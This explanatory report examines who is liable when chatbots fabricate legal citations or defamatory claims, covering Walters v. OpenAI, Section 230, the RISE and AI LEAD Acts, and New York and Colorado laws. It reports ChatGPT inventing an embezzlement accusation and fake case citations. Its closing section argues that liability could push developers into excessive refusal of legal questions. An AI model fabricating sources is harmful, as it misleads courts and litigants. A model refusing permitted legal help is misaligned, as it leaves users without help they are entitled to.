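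Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) points out that lawyers who give reckless advice face malpractice suits, sanctions and disbarment, while AI providers do similar work and have so far faced none of these. This is a better argument for holding developers liable, but it supports giving them some duty of care, not requiring them to qualify as lawyers.

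### Warnings and *Walters v. OpenAI*

OpenAI has already won a case about a fabrication by ChatGPT. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) reports that it did this accurately when he pasted in parts of the complaint. When he gave it a link instead, it replied that it couldn't open documents. After he kept trying, it produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the group's money. Riehl worked out within an hour and a half that this was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

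In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three independent reasons:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned him repeatedly, and he knew from experience that it made things up.
- Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault.
- Walters admitted that he had suffered no harm.

On the second point, Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a chatbot it knew would produce falsehoods. The judge answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every error "no matter the care it took", which is strict liability rather than negligence. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts led the industry, and Walters didn't try to rebut him.

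None of the three reasons carries over easily to a fake citation. Unlike Riehl, a lawyer who files one usually believes it is real. The opponent and the judge, who bear much of the harm, never saw the chatbot's warnings. The opponent can also show a financial loss in legal fees. A better-prepared claimant could name a specific precaution, such as checking every citation against a database, which is a much lower standard than requiring a model that never errs.

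The ruling's reliance on industry practice is also open to criticism. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the standard by which courts would judge it. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the warnings to protect developers less as people come to trust AI more. That seems likely for pro se litigants. When the user is a lawyer, the warnings help the developer show that it took care and also help the court show that the lawyer didn't.

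### Section 230

American internet companies have a defence that most manufacturers lack. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, as Reason quotes it, no provider of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. If someone defames you on Facebook, you can sue the person who wrote the post but not the company.

Whether this law protects chatbot makers is unsettled. Chris Cox, who co-wrote it as a congressman, thinks it doesn't cover what a chatbot writes. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* reported that no court had explicitly extended the immunity to generative AI. A federal court in California issued a relevant ruling in March 2026. If other courts follow it, social media platforms may not have immunity for advertisements that their own AI tools produce, according to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026).

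Section 230 is weakest as a defense for fabricated cases and quotations, the errors that courts complain about most. Developers could argue that a model only rearranges what other people wrote, which has some force when a chatbot repeats a false statement from a website. The argument has almost no force when a case or quotation is invented, because it has no other author. For example, nobody had written the citation *Carr v. Gateway*, volume 944, page 602, until a model did or, less probably, Dela Torre did.

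Courts may not soon decide whether Section 230 covers chatbots, because both sides have reasons to avoid the question. OpenAI didn't invoke Section 230 in *Walters*, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests this was because the company could win on ordinary defamation law without risking a ruling that chatbots aren't covered. Claimants tend to base their complaints on how a system was designed rather than what it published. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that many of the first chatbot cases have gone ahead on that basis, with no need to discuss the statute.

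### Immunity when a professional is involved

Legislators could settle some of this, but their proposals conflict. The US Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), known as the RISE Act, would protect developers from civil liability for errors when a "learned professional", such as a lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish two documents before release, one describing the model's training, testing and limits, and the other giving the instructions that shape its behaviour. They would also have to explain the known ways the product fails, and update all this within 30 days of releasing a new version or finding a serious new fault. The immunity wouldn't cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

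Senator Cynthia Lummis, in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), presents the bill as confirming that professionals must verify AI output and stand behind their advice. Lawyers already have these duties by law, and since blaming one party need not reduce another's blame, it doesn't follow that the developer should have no liability.

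The bill defines "developer" to include any company that sells an AI product under its own name, so the immunity would also cover legal tool vendors. It would help them more than it would help OpenAI. A vendor that sells only to lawyers would lose most of its exposure to liability, while OpenAI would still face claims from pro se users of the same model, which would give it a reason to improve the model.

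The other definition, of "learned professional", may defeat the purpose of the immunity. It covers someone who, among other things, "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools". A lawyer who pastes three cases into a brief without opening them has not exercised that judgment. If courts applied the definition to the particular brief, the immunity would apply mainly where the lawyer had checked the citations, and not where most of the trouble arises. But they might read it as a general description of what lawyers do, which is probably what the drafters meant.

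AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) shows no cosponsors for the bill and no action on it after its introduction in June 2025.

### Treating AI as a product

The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue AI developers under a federal version of product liability. A claimant could win by showing careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* quotes one supporting group, which argues that product liability law already covers everything from car brakes to aspirin.

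The bill would remove several obstacles that a sanctioned lawyer now faces. It declares AI systems to be products. It counts "financial or reputational injury" as harm, which avoids the economic loss rule. It also bars terms that unreasonably limit liability, so a cap of one year's subscription fees might not be enforceable.

A claim over careless design would normally require proof of a reasonable alternative design, and an obvious candidate is one that looks up whether a cited case exists. A claim over warnings would be harder for lawyers to win than for others. Developers needn't warn of a risk that is "open and obvious" to an ordinary user, and after more than two thousand recorded matters, a court could well think the risk is obvious to lawyers. It may be much less obvious to someone filing their first lawsuit.

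Three parts of the bill's drafting would cause trouble. The bill does not expressly reduce damages when the claimant was also careless, so D might try to recover the whole $6,000 in fees from the developer instead of a share. It allows individuals and government lawyers to sue but does not list companies, even though its headings refer to harm to a "business", so Nippon might be unable to use it. It would also make a developer and a deployer "jointly and severally liable" for the portion of harm that each caused, which is confusing because that kind of liability normally covers the whole loss.

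PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still lists the bill as introduced. Both federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

### State laws

New York's Senate Bill S7263 targets chatbots that do the work of licensed professionals. Mondaq's *Artificial Advice, Real Liability* explains that people could sue whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot for their actual losses, and recover legal fees if the violation was wilful. Operators would have to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, but that notice wouldn't protect them from liability. In *Walters*, by contrast, notices helped OpenAI win.

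The bill's title refers to chatbots "impersonating" professionals, which few people would defend. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that the text reaches far beyond impersonation and leaves courts to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. The bill hasn't passed, and senators may have amended it since these descriptions appeared. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows it going to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, 2026.

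Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2026 Colorado law that replaces the state's earlier AI Act. In discrimination claims over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced, the law divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. This rule doesn't cover fake citations, since they aren't discrimination, but another state could copy the idea for them.

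Here is how the four would treat one fabricated case that costs the opponent $2,000 to expose:

| Law or bill | Status | A lawyer files it | A pro se litigant files it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Introduced, no further action | The developer owes nothing if it met the conditions and wasn't reckless | No immunity, so existing state law applies |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced | The developer may be liable for a missing lookup, but probably not for a missing warning | The developer may be liable for either |
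| New York S7263 | In a Senate committee | Probably little effect, because a licensed lawyer gave the advice | The litigant could sue for losses such as a fine, despite any notice |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Passed | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

If a state copied Colorado's rule for citations, it would work better when a lawyer filed the fabricated citations than when a pro se litigant did. Suppose the citations cost the opponent $2,000, and a court puts 80% of the fault on the lawyer and 20% on the developer. The lawyer pays $1,600, the developer pays $400, and the opponent recovers the full amount. The court might split the fault equally between a pro se litigant and the developer, since the litigant had less ability to check the citations. If the litigant has no money, the opponent recovers only the developer's $1,000.

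Nguyen and colleagues suggest fixing this with an exception that would impose joint and several liability on those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. The opponent could then collect the full $2,000 from a careless developer. But a developer found even slightly at fault would also have to cover the share of any litigant who misused its product and couldn't pay. That may be tolerable when a fake citation costs the opponent $2,000, but in a campaign like the one Nippon alleges, the developer could owe a large sum for a small share of the blame.

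### Better answers or fewer answers

The strongest reason to hold developers liable is that they can change how often a model guesses. Training rewards guessing, and liability would supply the missing penalty, but that penalty could easily be too large.

Suppose a developer earns two cents each time its chatbot answers a legal question. If one in 200 fabricated cases ends up in a court filing, and each one filed costs the opposing party $2,000, then each fabrication costs other people $10 on average. That is 500 times what the developer earns from the answer. Under the earlier rule for when guessing is worthwhile, a developer that had to cover that cost would want its model to cite a case only when the model's confidence that the case was real exceeded 99.8%.

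A developer can manage this for fabricated cases, because a lookup can check whether a case exists. Without a lookup, the developer would owe an average of 20 cents per answer. If the lookup catches 95% of the fakes, that falls to one cent, and the developer still makes a profit. But if the developer must also pay for real cases that the model misdescribes, and these errors are as common and as costly, it owes another 20 cents per answer that a lookup can't remove, and its cheapest option is to stop answering legal questions.

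That could be a bad result even though the developer had paid only for real harm. An answer might be worth $5 to someone who can't afford a lawyer, while the developer earns two cents from it. Developers who are liable for the harm their answers do, but receive little of the benefit, will refuse to answer too often. A vendor that charges lawyers $50 a brief keeps more of the benefit, so it has more reason to stay in the market.

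Pro se litigants would lose the most from refusals, and fake citations also hurt them most directly. Dela Torre may be an example of both. She presumably couldn't have filed nearly 90 papers without ChatGPT, and she would probably have been better off if it had told her that her lawyer was right. But a rule that made it refuse to discuss settlements would also keep it from helping someone whose lawyer was wrong.

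The other worry is that lawyers would check less if they could make OpenAI pay for their mistakes. This is easy to exaggerate, because fines, suspensions and referrals would stay with the lawyer, and a court could still reduce the lawyer's claim for not having opened the cases. The danger is greater under a law like the AI LEAD Act, which doesn't say how to reduce a claim when the claimant was careless. Immunity for developers would keep lawyers careful, but it would give developers no reason to protect the opponents of lawyers who still don't check.

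Developers may also respond to liability by adding warnings instead of improving citations, particularly if courts follow *Walters*. Another line of small print is easy to add but, judging by the experiments, changes little. A notice that a particular case couldn't be found is more useful, and it would give a judge good grounds for being stricter with a litigant who cited the case anyway. A law could require developers to provide such notices without making them liable for every legal opinion their models give.
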